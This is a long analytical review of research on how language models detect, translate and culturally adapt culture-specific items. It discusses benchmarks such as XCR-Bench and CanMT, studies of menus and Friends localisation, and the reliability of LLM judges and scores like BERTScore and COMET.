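These results are old for this field. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the other seven models in the main comparison came out between December 2024 and March 2025. The newest model with an identification score in the paper is DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, which was given only the one test, without its reasoning mode. Current models would probably do better, but these scores don't show by how much. Even a better model might not get close to 100, because it would still have to guess that "games" belongs to the item and "celebration" doesn't.

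A more recent study suggests that noticing a problem and marking its exact words are separate skills. Vieira, Amaro and Nixon (2026), in *Assessing LLMs for Culturally Sensitive Communication in European Portuguese*, gave 60 sentences to seven people and three open models small enough to run on a local computer. Half the sentences contained a problem such as an insult, a stereotype or a cultural misunderstanding, and half were neutral. The models identified the problem sentences better than the non-experts and almost as well as the experts, but they were less precise about which words caused the problem.

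These aren't culture-specific items in the translator's sense, and 60 sentences is a small test. But making half of the sentences neutral is a good idea. Kabir and colleagues built every sentence in XCR-Bench around an item, so it doesn't test whether a model can leave a sentence unmarked, as a translator does with most sentences in a book.

Researchers already use models to find items. *TALES* (2025), a study of how language models represent culture in the stories they write, used GPT-4.1 to extract the items from each story. It prompted the model for one category at a time and included the category's definition, which sensibly narrows the task. But any count made this way leaves out the items the model misses, and GPT-4o missed about a third of the readers' cultural difficulties in the Goodreads study. GPT-4.1 is a different model and had a different task, so its error rate would need checking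 against human readers.

Another approach is to ask where something is common instead of whether it is culture-specific. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) has a model estimate how general a sentence is in each of several cultures, then calculates how far the estimate for the target culture stands out from the others. This separated culture-specific sentences from general ones more clearly than asking the model directly for a specificity score.

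The method suits Franco Aixelá's view that specificity is relative, because the user chooses which cultures to compare. "We're decorating the house for Halloween" should score low for the United States when the comparison is with Canada and Ireland, but high when it is with Bangladesh and Egypt. The method rates whole sentences, though, so a translator would still have to find the culture-specific word.

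## Can models translate the items?

*Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, an early test, uses English sentences from Wikipedia paired with versions in Chinese, French, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. A program linked phrases in each sentence to their Wikipedia pages, and a phrase counted as an item if its page fell into one of 18 subject categories that the researchers had matched by hand to Newmark's five. This method takes little manual work, but it only finds things that have a Wikipedia page, so it would miss a habit such as thanking a stranger.

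For English and Chinese, the researchers measured how often a model's version was easier to understand than the human reference. GPT-4o did most of the judging. On items with no established Chinese name, GPT-3.5 won 31.7% of the comparisons, and 41.3% when its prompt included an explanation from Wikipedia. (These percentages fit a sample of 63 sentences, in which case the improvement was six sentences.)

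Including an explanation in the prompt can help, as it did with "polenta". When given the dictionary translation, which spells out the sound in Chinese characters, GPT-3.5 copied it. With an explanation instead, it wrote "cheese corn porridge", which the judge preferred. But judging translations by how easy they are to understand favours neutral wording regardless of the text's purpose, and a food writer might well want to keep the Italian name.

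In *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 4,275 dish names in Chinese and English from Chinese restaurants in the UK. They chose restaurants where the average meal cost more than £20, to avoid menus translated with Google Translate. Two translators labelled the names, and a third settled disagreements. Just over half of the names contained a culture-specific item.

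Zhang and colleagues also looked for the items automatically. Their simplest method translated each name into English with one system and back into Chinese with another, then marked the words that had changed. This is close to a mechanical version of Newmark's literal-translation test. On figurative names such as "ants climbing a tree", a dish of noodles with minced pork, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77, against 68 for GPT-4o. On plainer items such as "sweet and sour" it scored only 38, against 49 for GPT-4o, presumably because many of them have a standard translation and come back unchanged.

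To improve the translations, the researchers gave the models a recipe for a similar dish and instructions based on translation theory. One prompt asked for a cultural, a functional and a descriptive equivalent, and then the best of the three. Another asked the models to neutralise the name by using ingredients and cooking methods. GPT-3.5's score on the most figurative names rose from 43.9 to 51.6 with a recipe and the neutralisation prompt, as measured by COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings of translations. Asking GPT-3.5 for a cultural equivalent alone made almost no difference.

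Ten people then rated the translations of 45 dishes, and for GPT-4o they also liked neutralisation best. The average rating for the most figurative names rose from 3.65 to 6.85 out of 10. This fits Marco's finding that human translators mostly use neutral wording for food. However, all ten raters were native Chinese speakers. Ratings from British diners who had never heard of the dishes would have been a better test of whether the English names worked.

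### Novels in twelve directions

Yuan and colleagues moved the test to fiction, where an item may have to do more than convey information. Their benchmark, CanMT, came out in April 2026 and has 1,470 sentences with professional translations. The sentences come from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, Yasunari Kawabata's *The Old Capital* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. They cover twelve translation directions: to and from Chinese for English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian, and to and from English for Spanish and Japanese.

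CanMT tests only items that two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, marked as culture-specific. Yuan and colleagues pooled the results and used a third model, DeepSeek, to filter them. Human annotators then removed or corrected sentence pairs that didn't match, but they weren't instructed to check whether the items were culture-specific.

Each translation gets a score from 1 to 7 on five scales:

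| Scale | What it measures | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual accuracy | Whether the item means what the author intended | The item |
| Cultural adaptation | Whether the new readers will understand and accept the item | The item |
| Functional equivalence | Whether the sentence does the same job, such as criticising someone | The sentence |
| Fidelity | Whether the literal meaning and content survive | The sentence |
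| Naturalness | Whether it reads like something a native speaker wrote | The sentence |

The overall score is the average of the five scales, which is slightly odd because a translation choice that raises one score can lower another. For example, "speak of the devil" adapts the Chinese saying about Cao Cao well but loses the literal meaning that counts toward fidelity.

Grok-4.1 had the best overall score, 5.18, followed by GPT-4 with 5.14 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 5.08. A score of 5 means "relatively good" and 4 means "average". Google Translate got 4.50, and NLLB-200, a specialised translation model, got 3.10. Larger models generally did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 4.10 for the smallest model tested to 4.91 for the largest.

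The paper gives no score for the professional translations, so it is hard to tell how much models could improve on 5.18. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and current ones may do better. Memorization may also have raised the scores, since the models probably saw at least some of these famous novels and their translations in training.

The scores also depend on the model's general skill in the target language. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.97 when translating *To Live* into English but only 3.30 when translating it into Russian. The Chinese novel is the same in both cases, so most of that difference probably comes from the model's weak Russian rather than gaps in its knowledge of Chinese culture.

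Letting a model reason before it answers raised the overall score by 0.09 to 0.18 points. All five models tested improved, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. GPT-4o gained 0.15 points just from a change in temperature, which controls how random the output is. Reasoning improved fidelity most and naturalness least.

Yuan and colleagues also had models translate each text with a plain request, with instructions for Newmark's semantic translation (close to the author's meaning), and with instructions for his communicative translation (aimed at the effect on readers). For most models, the plain version was more similar to the semantic version than to the communicative one, and this held at several temperatures. They conclude that models tend towards semantic translation by default.

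That seems likely, but the similarity measure may exaggerate it. Under the semantic prompt, the model had to stay close to the source wording, which leaves few ways to write the sentence. The communicative prompt allowed rewording, so its results would probably differ more from any other version.

The communicative prompt mostly changed the wording around the item. It raised GPT-4o's naturalness score by 0.33 points and lowered its fidelity score by 0.16. The prompt also told models to adapt "culturally specific items", but the judge's scores for cultural adaptation hardly changed, rising in seven of the twelve model settings and falling in five, never by more than 0.1.

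### How far to trust the judge

The judge was GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model. To check it, two professional bilingual annotators each scored 100 translations in each direction. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if unrelated.

| Scale | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between the judge and the people |
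| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Functional equivalence | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means the two people put about 71% of pairs of translations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The judge's tau of 0.39 corresponds to about 70%.

The judge is nearly as good as a second person on these figures, but the comparison favours it. Before calculating the judge's agreement, Yuan and colleagues dropped the translations on which the two people differed by more than two points. They also compared the judge with the average of the two human scores, which is less noisy than either person's score. They took neither step when calculating the agreement between people.

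The judge isn't very consistent with itself either. When GPT-5-nano scored about 1,400 translations a second time, the tau between its two sets of cultural adaptation scores was 0.62. A single score is therefore rough, but averages over hundreds of sentences are much more reliable, unless the judge is consistently biased in one direction.

Showing the judge the professional translation raised its agreement with people on cultural adaptation from 0.36 to 0.39. In one case, a translation had mistranslated the Chinese *li*, about half a kilometre, as "miles". The judge gave it 6 for fidelity before seeing the professional translation and 3 afterwards.

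In another case, a translation kept the Chinese unit *jin*, and the judge gave it 2 for contextual accuracy and recommended kilograms. When the judge was given the professional translation, which also kept *jin*, it raised the score to 6. Keeping the unit and converting it are both reasonable procedures, so the score partly reflected whether the model had made the same choice as one particular translator.

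Older automatic measures have a worse problem, which is that they agree only weakly with human judgements of culture-specific phrases. In *From Words to Worlds*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese-English benchmark of 7,959 examples and asked people whether each translation expressed the marked phrase correctly. The correlation with those judgements was 0.45 for COMET and 0.30 for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference. A new measure that Han and colleagues based on types of cultural error reached 0.68. COMET's weak result is a reason for caution about the menu scores, although the human ratings there pointed the same way.

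*Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness* reports a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4o's scores and a native Chinese speaker's on 200 translations. This is much less impressive than it looks, partly because the native speaker was one of the researchers. BLEU also reached 0.86 in the same comparison. Correlations this high suggest that the researchers compared average scores for the eight systems, which is a far easier test than matching the speaker's scores on individual sentences.

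### Names are easy and idioms are hard

To compare types of item, Yuan and colleagues used only sentences whose items all belonged to one category, as classified by GPT-4o.

| Category | Contextual accuracy | Cultural adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geographic and ecological items | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Social culture and customs | 4.58 | 4.83 |
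| Language symbols | 4.39 | 4.73 |

The high score for geography is unsurprising. The paper's example, the Yangtze River, has a standard English name that any large model will have seen many times. The scoring rules also allow a 7 on both scales for a commonly accepted translation, which makes it easier to score well on items that have one.

"Language symbols" covers proverbs, idioms, slang, wordplay and allusions. Newmark left language out of his list, so he wouldn't have called most of the hardest items in CanMT cultural words.

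This affects what the low score means. In one failure, the narrator of *To Live* says his father thought him hopeless from childhood, using a set phrase that literally means "beyond the help of medicine". The model wrote "I was raised without medicine, my mother said", misreading the idiom and changing the father to a mother. English has the same metaphor in "incurable", so an English reader would easily understand the idea. The model failed to recognise a fixed expression, which is a language problem more than a cultural one.

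Human raters found a similar order of difficulty, so the pattern in CanMT probably isn't just a result of the judge it used. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated translations by seven models. Holidays averaged 2.20 out of 3 and cultural concepts 2.19, but idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. The models also left idioms untranslated more often than the other categories.

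A benchmark's total score depends on how many idioms it includes. "Linguistic culture" is the largest category in the collection by Han and colleagues, with 32% of the examples. By CanMT's counts, language symbols make up 42% of the English items but 22% of the Japanese ones. A model could look worse at American culture than at Japanese culture simply because the American novels contained more idioms.

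### The knowledge-application gap

When a model translates an item badly, it may not know what the item means, or it may know and fail to use the knowledge. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a quiz:

1. GPT-4o received a sentence, one of its items and the professional translation. It wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the best translation of the item in that sentence.
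2. Only one of the four options could be right. The other three had to resemble it in wording or structure but contain a clear error of meaning or cultural function.
3. The model being tested answered the question.
4. A sentence counted as "known" if the model answered the questions about all its items correctly.
5. Yuan and colleagues compared the model's translation scores for known sentences with its scores for the rest.

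All seven models translated the known sentences better than the others. Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.11 for contextual accuracy on known sentences and 4.52 on the others. Its scores for cultural adaptation were 5.26 and 4.72. The much weaker Llama-3-8B scored 4.01 and 3.23 for contextual accuracy.

Knowledge probably does help, but known sentences may also be easier in other ways. A place name with a standard translation is easy both to pick from a list and to write. A sentence counts as known only if the model answers correctly for every item in it, so the known group probably contains more sentences with only one item. The results also combine all twelve directions, and a model with poor Russian will choose the wrong Russian option and write a bad Russian sentence. Comparing known and unknown sentences within one category and one direction would remove much of this problem, but with about 120 sentences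 per direction, the groups would be small.

Models still translated some known items badly. Yuan and colleagues call the share of poor translations among these items "non-negligible" and name the problem the "knowledge-application gap". In their example, a sentence from a Chinese novel says that women are stubborn and that nobody can change their minds once they are set on something. The item is *xinyan*, literally "heart-eye". The model correctly chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed".

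The example doesn't show that the model had learned what *xinyan* means. It is clear from the rest of the sentence that nobody can make her change, so anyone who understood that part could choose "stubbornness" without knowing the word. Choosing a translation is also easier than producing one, because the right answer is already on the page and the wrong ones contain clear errors. A model that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the questions right. In a stricter test, the model would have to translate or explain the item without any options.

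Some of the apparent failures may also be the judge's mistakes. "Heart-eyed" is obviously wrong, but the gap depends on individual scores, where the judge is less reliable.

Chance plays a part in some failures too. Yuan and colleagues took the lowest-scoring translations by five stronger models, including GPT-4o and Grok-4.1, and had each model try twice more. All three attempts scored 3 or less in 42% to 51% of the failures in contextual accuracy and 19% to 35% of those in cultural adaptation. These repeated failures suggest a real weakness, as Yuan and colleagues say. In the other cases, at least one new attempt scored above 3, so the model could produce a better translation than its first. The published quiz results don't include these five models, so they don't show whether the models failed repeatedly because they lacked the knowledge or because they didn't use it.

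A remedy that Yuan and colleagues tried offers better evidence that models have knowledge they don't use when translating. The model first listed the culture-specific items in a sentence, explained them and recommended translations. It then translated the sentence using these notes. It was given no new facts, so any improvement had to come from what it already knew or from the extra work.

The size of the improvement is unclear because the table of results contradicts its own caption. The caption says that the table compares scores with and without the remedy, which would make the gain in contextual accuracy about 0.7 to 0.8 points. But the column headings are the same as those in the quiz results, where they separate known from unknown sentences. The lower scores are also well below the models' ordinary averages: 3.81 for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, when its usual score was 4.13. The headings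 are therefore more likely to be right, and the remedy has to be compared with the earlier quiz results:

| Model | Known, ordinary | Known, two stages | Not known, ordinary | Not known, two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.77 | 5.01 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.89 | 5.21 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

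On this reading, the three Qwen models gained 0.16 to 0.32 points on known sentences and 0.07 to 0.19 on the others. Llama-3-8B didn't improve, and its scores for cultural adaptation fell. This contradicts the paper's statement that the remedy helped consistently.

The gains were larger on known sentences, as one would expect if the model leaves some of its knowledge unused in ordinary translation. But these gains were modest, and some of the benefit may come from giving the model a second pass at the sentence, since reasoning before translating also helped a little.

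*Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness* had found a similar effect with GPT-3.5. When the model itself explained the items before translating into Chinese, its win rate against the human references rose from 33.2% to 36.7%. With the same method, the win rate of LLaMA2-7B, a weaker model, fell from 11.3% to 10.3%. Together with the result for Llama-3-8B, these results suggest that explaining an item first helps only when the model can explain it correctly.

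## Can models adapt the items to another culture?

Translating "Halloween" requires knowing what the festival is. Adapting it for readers in Dhaka also requires knowing which festivals people celebrate there and choosing one that serves the same purpose in the text. Researchers began with a simpler version of this task, in which every item was a name.

### From Bill Gates to recipes

In *Adapting Entities across Languages and Cultures*, Peskov, Hangya and colleagues (2021) asked who the German Bill Gates might be. Their paper opens with "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE", which few Americans would understand. In their American version, Biden eats a Boston cream doughnut from Dunkin' Donuts on the Acela, a fast train. American readers can picture this more easily, but it reports something that didn't happen, so it might suit a comic novel but not a newspaper.

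They tried two main methods, neither of which used a chatbot. One searched Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for the person whose entry had the most similar headings, ignoring what the entry said under them. This made Woodrow Wilson a possible American equivalent of Angela Merkel, because his entry also lists a political party, a doctoral adviser, a religion and awards.

The other method used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use a word. The program took the numbers for Bill Gates, subtracted those for the United States, added those for Germany and looked for the nearest German name. Its top answer was Congstar, a mobile phone brand.

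Five Americans and five Germans did the task by hand, and five German translators rated all the results. They liked the human answers best, though even these averaged only between "related" and "similar" on a five-point scale. For Gates, people suggested Carl Benz, whose company created an industry, and the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. They also suggested Dietmar Hopp, a founder of the software company SAP (the paper says SAS), and Andreas von Bechtolsheim, who made his career in Silicon Valley. Each resembles Gates in a different way, and Peskov and colleagues conclude that no single answer is right. People did agree on some items, and everyone chose Bavaria as the German counterpart of California. Superman had no clear counterpart, probably because Germans already know him and don't need one.

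In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) consider automatic comparison with reference answers particularly unreliable for evaluating adaptation, and call for human judges who are sensitive to the culture.

By 2024 researchers were adapting whole recipes between Chinese and English-speaking cuisines. GPT-4 was impressive at adapting Chinese recipes into English, but worse than people at adapting English recipes into Chinese. Recipes are harder to adapt than names in one respect, because the replacements have to work together; a different flour, for example, may need a different amount of liquid.

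### *Friends* for an Indian audience

Dialogue has the same difficulty, since a joke may depend on a detail from three lines earlier. Singh and colleagues used 1,110 conversations from *Friends*, containing 11,812 lines. Three Indian annotators marked 3,192 places where an Indian audience might need a change. They sorted these into Newmark's five categories and four more: slang and figures of speech, offensive content, socially sensitive or taboo topics, and humour. The additions go well beyond culture-specific items as translators usually define them. For example, "naked" is marked as taboo, though Indian viewers would understand the word.

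The annotators also rated how foreign each item is in India:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Foreign in origin but now common | Pizza, chocolate, cricket, coffee |
| 2 | Recognised, but somewhat foreign in use or significance | Sushi, beer, Christmas, Superman |
| 3 | Largely unfamiliar or distinctly foreign | Kimono, rodeo, Thanksgiving |

Singh and colleagues left out level 1, so the 3,192 items are all at levels 2 and 3. This puts into practice Franco Aixelá's point that an item is specific only relative to a reader. The ratings depend on the three annotators, who discussed each case until they agreed. The final ratings don't show how much the annotators differed at first, and the Indian readers of the Goodreads reviews differed a lot.

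Singh and colleagues then had three models adapt the conversations. The models had to keep the text in English, leave the characters' names unchanged, preserve the intent and humour, and change anything too foreign, offensive or taboo. The instructions included two examples: baseball became cricket, and a kiss became a handshake. The researchers counted how many marked items had disappeared from each new version, and Mixtral, the LLM judge, scored whole conversations from 1 to 5.

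| | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked items changed | 45% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Edits of any kind | 3,256 | 12,177 | 5,747 |
| Localisation (how Indian it seems) | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Naturalness | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Content preserved | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Stereotyping (lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the share of items changed measures the amount of adaptation more than its quality. A model that deleted every item would score 100%. They also point out that many uses of adaptation don't require changing everything, so 83% isn't necessarily better than 45%. The models did change a larger share of the items at level 3 than at level 2, which is sensible.

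Llama-3 8B changed far more than it needed to. It altered about 2,640 of the marked items but made 12,177 edits, so most of its edits were probably to unmarked text. In one conversation it renamed Monica "Nalini Goyal", against its instructions. A friend in that scene guesses that Monica has had sex. Llama-2 kept the line, Llama-3 70B changed the guess to "a romantic getaway", and Llama-3 8B changed the plot by having the friend guess that she had got married.

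Llama-2 scored best for naturalness and content, but it also changed the least text. A model that copied the original would score even higher on both. Among Llama-2's conversations, the more localised ones tended to be less natural, so there is a tension between the two aims. But Llama-3 70B showed no such link, and it beat Llama-3 8B on localisation, naturalness, content and stereotyping with half as many edits. A better model can apparently make a text more Indian without making it as awkward.

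Some edits insert an Indian item that doesn't fit the scene. In one scene Paul suggests breaking something valuable that belongs to an ex, and Monica offers "leg?" Llama-2 changed this to "Bindi?", the decorative dot worn on the forehead, which is usually a sticker and can't be broken. "Leg" didn't need adapting. In another scene Monica asks whether Paul wants to spell something out with noodles. Two models changed the noodles to naan and the third to gulab jamun, a round sweet in syrup. Both are Indian foods, but it would be hard to spell anything with them.

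Some failures are less obvious. In Friends, Joey explains that Chandler's old roommate was Jewish and these are the only candles they have, then wishes everyone a happy Chanukah. In Llama-3 70B's version, the roommate was Hindu, the candles are diyas (small oil lamps) and Joey wishes everyone a happy Diwali. Each replacement is reasonable by itself, but the joke needs a minority festival to explain the odd candles, and in India a Hindu roommate wouldn't be worth mentioning.

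The same model did well with a scene in which Monica asks Angela and Bob where they grew up. It changed their answers from "Brooklyn Heights" and "Cleveland" to "Bandra" and "Ahmedabad". Monica believes they are brother and sister, so the scene only works if the two places are far apart, as they are in both versions.

Mixtral judged more than 99% of each model's edits correct. It was probably too lenient, since Singh and colleagues conclude that models often struggle to reason about the objects they put in and so lose the original message. Mixtral's scores for whole conversations matched human ratings fairly well on naturalness (a Kendall's tau of 0.63) and localisation (0.60), but less well on preserved content (0.39). The 1.00 for offensiveness means little, since almost every conversation got the lowest possible score.

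This check used 100 conversations, all from Llama-2. It therefore doesn't show how well the judge handles heavily adapted text, where content is most at risk. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would very likely avoid mistakes like the one with the bindi. The Diwali joke is a better test, because adapting it requires identifying what makes the original funny.

### XCR-Bench's four kinds of equivalence

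Kabir and colleagues went back to single sentences but covered more cultures. Their annotators could adapt an item in four ways, which the guidelines illustrate for Arabic:

| Kind | Original | Adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct equivalent | Pub gathering | *Qahwa* (coffee) gathering |
| Functionally similar | Trick-or-treating | Children receiving Eid gifts |
| Neutral term | Friendly banter | Light-hearted teasing |
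| Non-transferable | They met through a dating app | None |

A direct equivalent is supposed to be identical or nearly so, but the category includes replacing beer with coffee, which is a looser match. The boundary with "functionally similar" is therefore vague, though this shouldn't affect the scores, which depend only on the wording.

The choice of annotators matters more. The Arabic annotators were undergraduates in Saudi Arabia, so "Arabic culture" in this test mostly means what two of these students thought suitable, subject to the expert's final choice. The Chinese annotators were PhD students in Britain, and the Bengali ones were PhD students in Britain or the United States. According to the main text, each culture had two annotators, but according to an appendix, each *language* had two, so it is unclear whether two or four people wrote the Bengali versions for West Bengal and Bangladesh.

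The models had more freedom than the annotators because they could choose any of Newmark's twelve procedures, including keeping the word and explaining it. They most often reported combining two procedures, and the most common single choice was a cultural equivalent. But a model that wrote "Halloween, an American festival" would be scored against a reference answer such as "the Lantern Festival", so it would lose points for using a procedure that its instructions allowed.

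Kabir and colleagues also rank the procedures by score. Several of the top-ranked procedures have a perfect average of 1.00, such as a cultural equivalent combined with a literal translation in one model's Arabic output. A perfect average is so unlikely in this task that these figures probably come from one or two answers each.

These are the average scores of the eight models, out of 100:

| Target culture | Item, in English | Item, in target language | Sentence, in English | Sentence, in target language |
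| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| Chinese | 35.1 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Bengali (West Bengal) | 31.0 | 44.8 | 78.6 | 70.8 |
| Bengali (Bangladesh) | 28.9 | 43.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |

The item scores are much higher in the target language. Kabir and colleagues report improvements of 51% to 55% for Chinese and Arabic and 30% to 35% for Bengali, but they seem to have divided the gain by the final score instead of the starting one. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are more than 100% for Chinese and Arabic and 45% to 50% for Bengali.

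They conclude that models adapt Western content fairly well when writing in the target language, but have more difficulty expressing non-Western ideas in English. One possible reason they give is that some words have to be spelled by sound in English, such as *ganbei* (a Chinese toast) and *pahela baishakh* (the Bengali New Year). Whether this conclusion holds depends on how the scores work.

### What BERTScore measures

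The scores come from a measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for machine translation and image captions. Older measures count shared words, which can mislead. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", two such measures prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to recognise the paraphrase:

1. A language model such as BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
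2. For each word in the answer, a program finds the most similar word in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision, P.
3. For each word in the reference, it finds the most similar word in the answer. This average is the recall, R.
4. The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "Lantern Festival" and a model writes "Mid-Autumn Festival". If the two uses of "Festival" have a similarity of 0.9, and "Lantern" has a similarity of 0.5 to "Mid-Autumn" (treated here as one word), then P, R and the score are all 0.7.

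In practice even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores, so the scores are hard to interpret. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline, b, by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs, and rescale each score to (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). The 0.7 above becomes 0.5 if the baseline is 0.4, and 0.25 if it is 0.6.

BERTScore is a sensible way to recognise paraphrases, but two good adaptations of one item, such as the two Bengali ones for "long drive", often aren't paraphrases of each other. An item score of 30 may therefore be a decent result, and it doesn't mean that 30% of the adaptations were right. In the menu study by Zhang and colleagues, COMET ranked a prompt asking for equivalents highest while people preferred neutral wording, which is another reason for caution about automatic scores.

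Kabir and colleagues could have learned what counts as a good score by scoring one annotator's first answers against the other's. If two native speakers got 40, a score of 35 would be good for a model.

### Whether models really adapt better in the target language

Scores are also hard to compare between languages because each language has its own scoring model. Kabir and colleagues used a standard English BERT for the English versions and separate Arabic, Chinese and Bengali models for the others. They say that rescaling makes scores more comparable across models. But Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, who calculate a new baseline for every language and every scoring model, say that rescaling is only meant to make scores easier to read. It sets the score for unrelated sentences to about zero, which doesn't ensure that a half-right answer gets the same score in Arabic as in English.

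The sentence scores suggest that the scales do differ. In English, the model and the annotator can both keep most of the original sentence, so their versions will share many words. In the target language, both have to write every word afresh, so their versions can differ more and the sentence score should be lower. It is lower for Bengali, by seven or eight points, but higher for Arabic and Chinese, by ten or eleven. The annotators may have rewritten the English sentences more freely, but it seems more likely that the Arabic and Chinese scoring models just give higher scores.

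The scores also differ little between models. All eight have Chinese sentence scores between 83.1 and 83.9. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 differ greatly in size and did very differently at identification, but they are within 0.8 points of each other on every adaptation score the paper reports. Either they wrote very similar adaptations or this measure doesn't capture the differences.

A simpler check, without BERTScore, would be for a bilingual reader to count how often each model used the same item in its English and target-language versions of a sentence. If a model used Eid in both, its cultural choice was equally good in both, and any difference between the two item scores comes from the wording or the scoring.

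In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues tested whether models have better access to local knowledge in the local language or in English. A model might know more about Bengal in Bengali but still score lower than in English because its Bengali is weak. To separate the two effects, they gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Only some of the questions needed local knowledge.

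They estimated each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, so that the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)). They then compared abilities:

- The gap on general questions is the ability in the local language minus the ability in English. It measures how well the model handles the language.
- The gap on local questions is calculated the same way, but combines language skill with access to knowledge.
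- Subtracting the gap on general questions from the gap on local questions leaves the knowledge advantage of the local language.

On general questions, every model shown in the main comparison did better in English, whatever the other language. The average gap was −0.79, so a model that would get a question right 50% of the time in English would get it right about 31% of the time in the other language. Results on local questions were mixed. The gap was +0.48 for Chinese, slightly negative for Arabic, and −0.26 on average for Bengali and Greek, so the same 50% would become 62% in Chinese and 44% in Bengali and Greek. Subtracting the general gap for Bengali and Greek, which was −0.95, leaves a knowledge advantage of about 0.7 for the local language. This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

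This supports part of what Kabir and colleagues say, since models may well recall Bengali customs more easily in Bengali, but it doesn't support a gap as large as theirs. In the 2026 study, weak language skills in Arabic and Bengali more than cancelled the advantage on average, while the item scores in XCR-Bench rose by 36 and 14 points. The tasks are different, though. The 2026 study didn't test open-ended writing, and in XCR-Bench the source sentence is in English even when the answer isn't.

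The study's result may also be too high, because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions were written in English, while most of the local ones were written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. If translation usually makes a question slightly worse, it favors English on the general questions and the local language on the local ones. Both effects would increase the apparent knowledge advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

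### West Bengal and Bangladesh

The scores for West Bengal and Bangladesh come from the same scoring model, so they are on the same scale. About 59% of Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and 38% in West Bengal, and about 71% of all Bengali speakers are Muslim. The prompt specified only a "Bengali" adaptation, so a model that reflected these proportions would lean towards Bangladesh.

The models leaned the other way, towards West Bengal. Kabir and colleagues report five statistically significant differences of 1.2 to 3 points, all in item scores, for GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. The paper emphasises that every significant difference favours West Bengal, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only higher scores for West Bengal. Even a large difference in favour of Bangladesh would have counted as not significant. The researchers also ran 32 tests, so one or two would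 probably have come out significant by chance.

The averages are better evidence. All eight models have higher item scores for West Bengal in both English and Bengali, which would be surprising if they had no preference. But the differences are small, and when the paper averages across categories instead, three models have very slightly higher scores for Bangladesh in their Bengali versions, presumably because small categories then count as much as large ones.

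A higher score also shows only that the answers resemble the West Bengal references more. This could happen without any regional preference if, for example, the annotators for West Bengal changed fewer words or used more common ones. The models' choices are more direct evidence. Kabir and colleagues say that models frequently chose the Hindu or West Bengali option, replacing Christmas or Halloween with Puja rather than Eid, and using *dada* rather than *bhai* for "brother". These examples are convincing but limited, because the paper gives no counts. It would be easy to count the festivals, and to repeat the test with prompts that ask for Bangladesh by name. If a model then switched to Eid, its default would be questionable, but it could adapt items for both places.

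### Is Eid a fair equivalent of Halloween?

Replacing Halloween with Puja may be more than a regional habit. Durga Puja falls in September or October and fills the streets of Kolkata with decorations, so in season and appearance it is closer to Halloween than Eid is.

Eid works well enough in the sentence about decorating the house at the weekend, which needs a festival that families look forward to and decorate for. Children get gifts or money at Eid and eat a lot of sweets, so even the comparison with trick-or-treating makes some sense.

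But Eid-ul-Fitr marks the end of a month of fasting and begins with prayers, while for most Americans Halloween is a night of dressing up and pretending to be scared. If the next sentence says that the children are going as skeletons, Eid doesn't fit. Some Muslim readers would also find the substitution odd or disrespectful. And because Eid has the importance that Christmas has in America, an adapter who uses it for Halloween will have trouble replacing Christmas later in the story.

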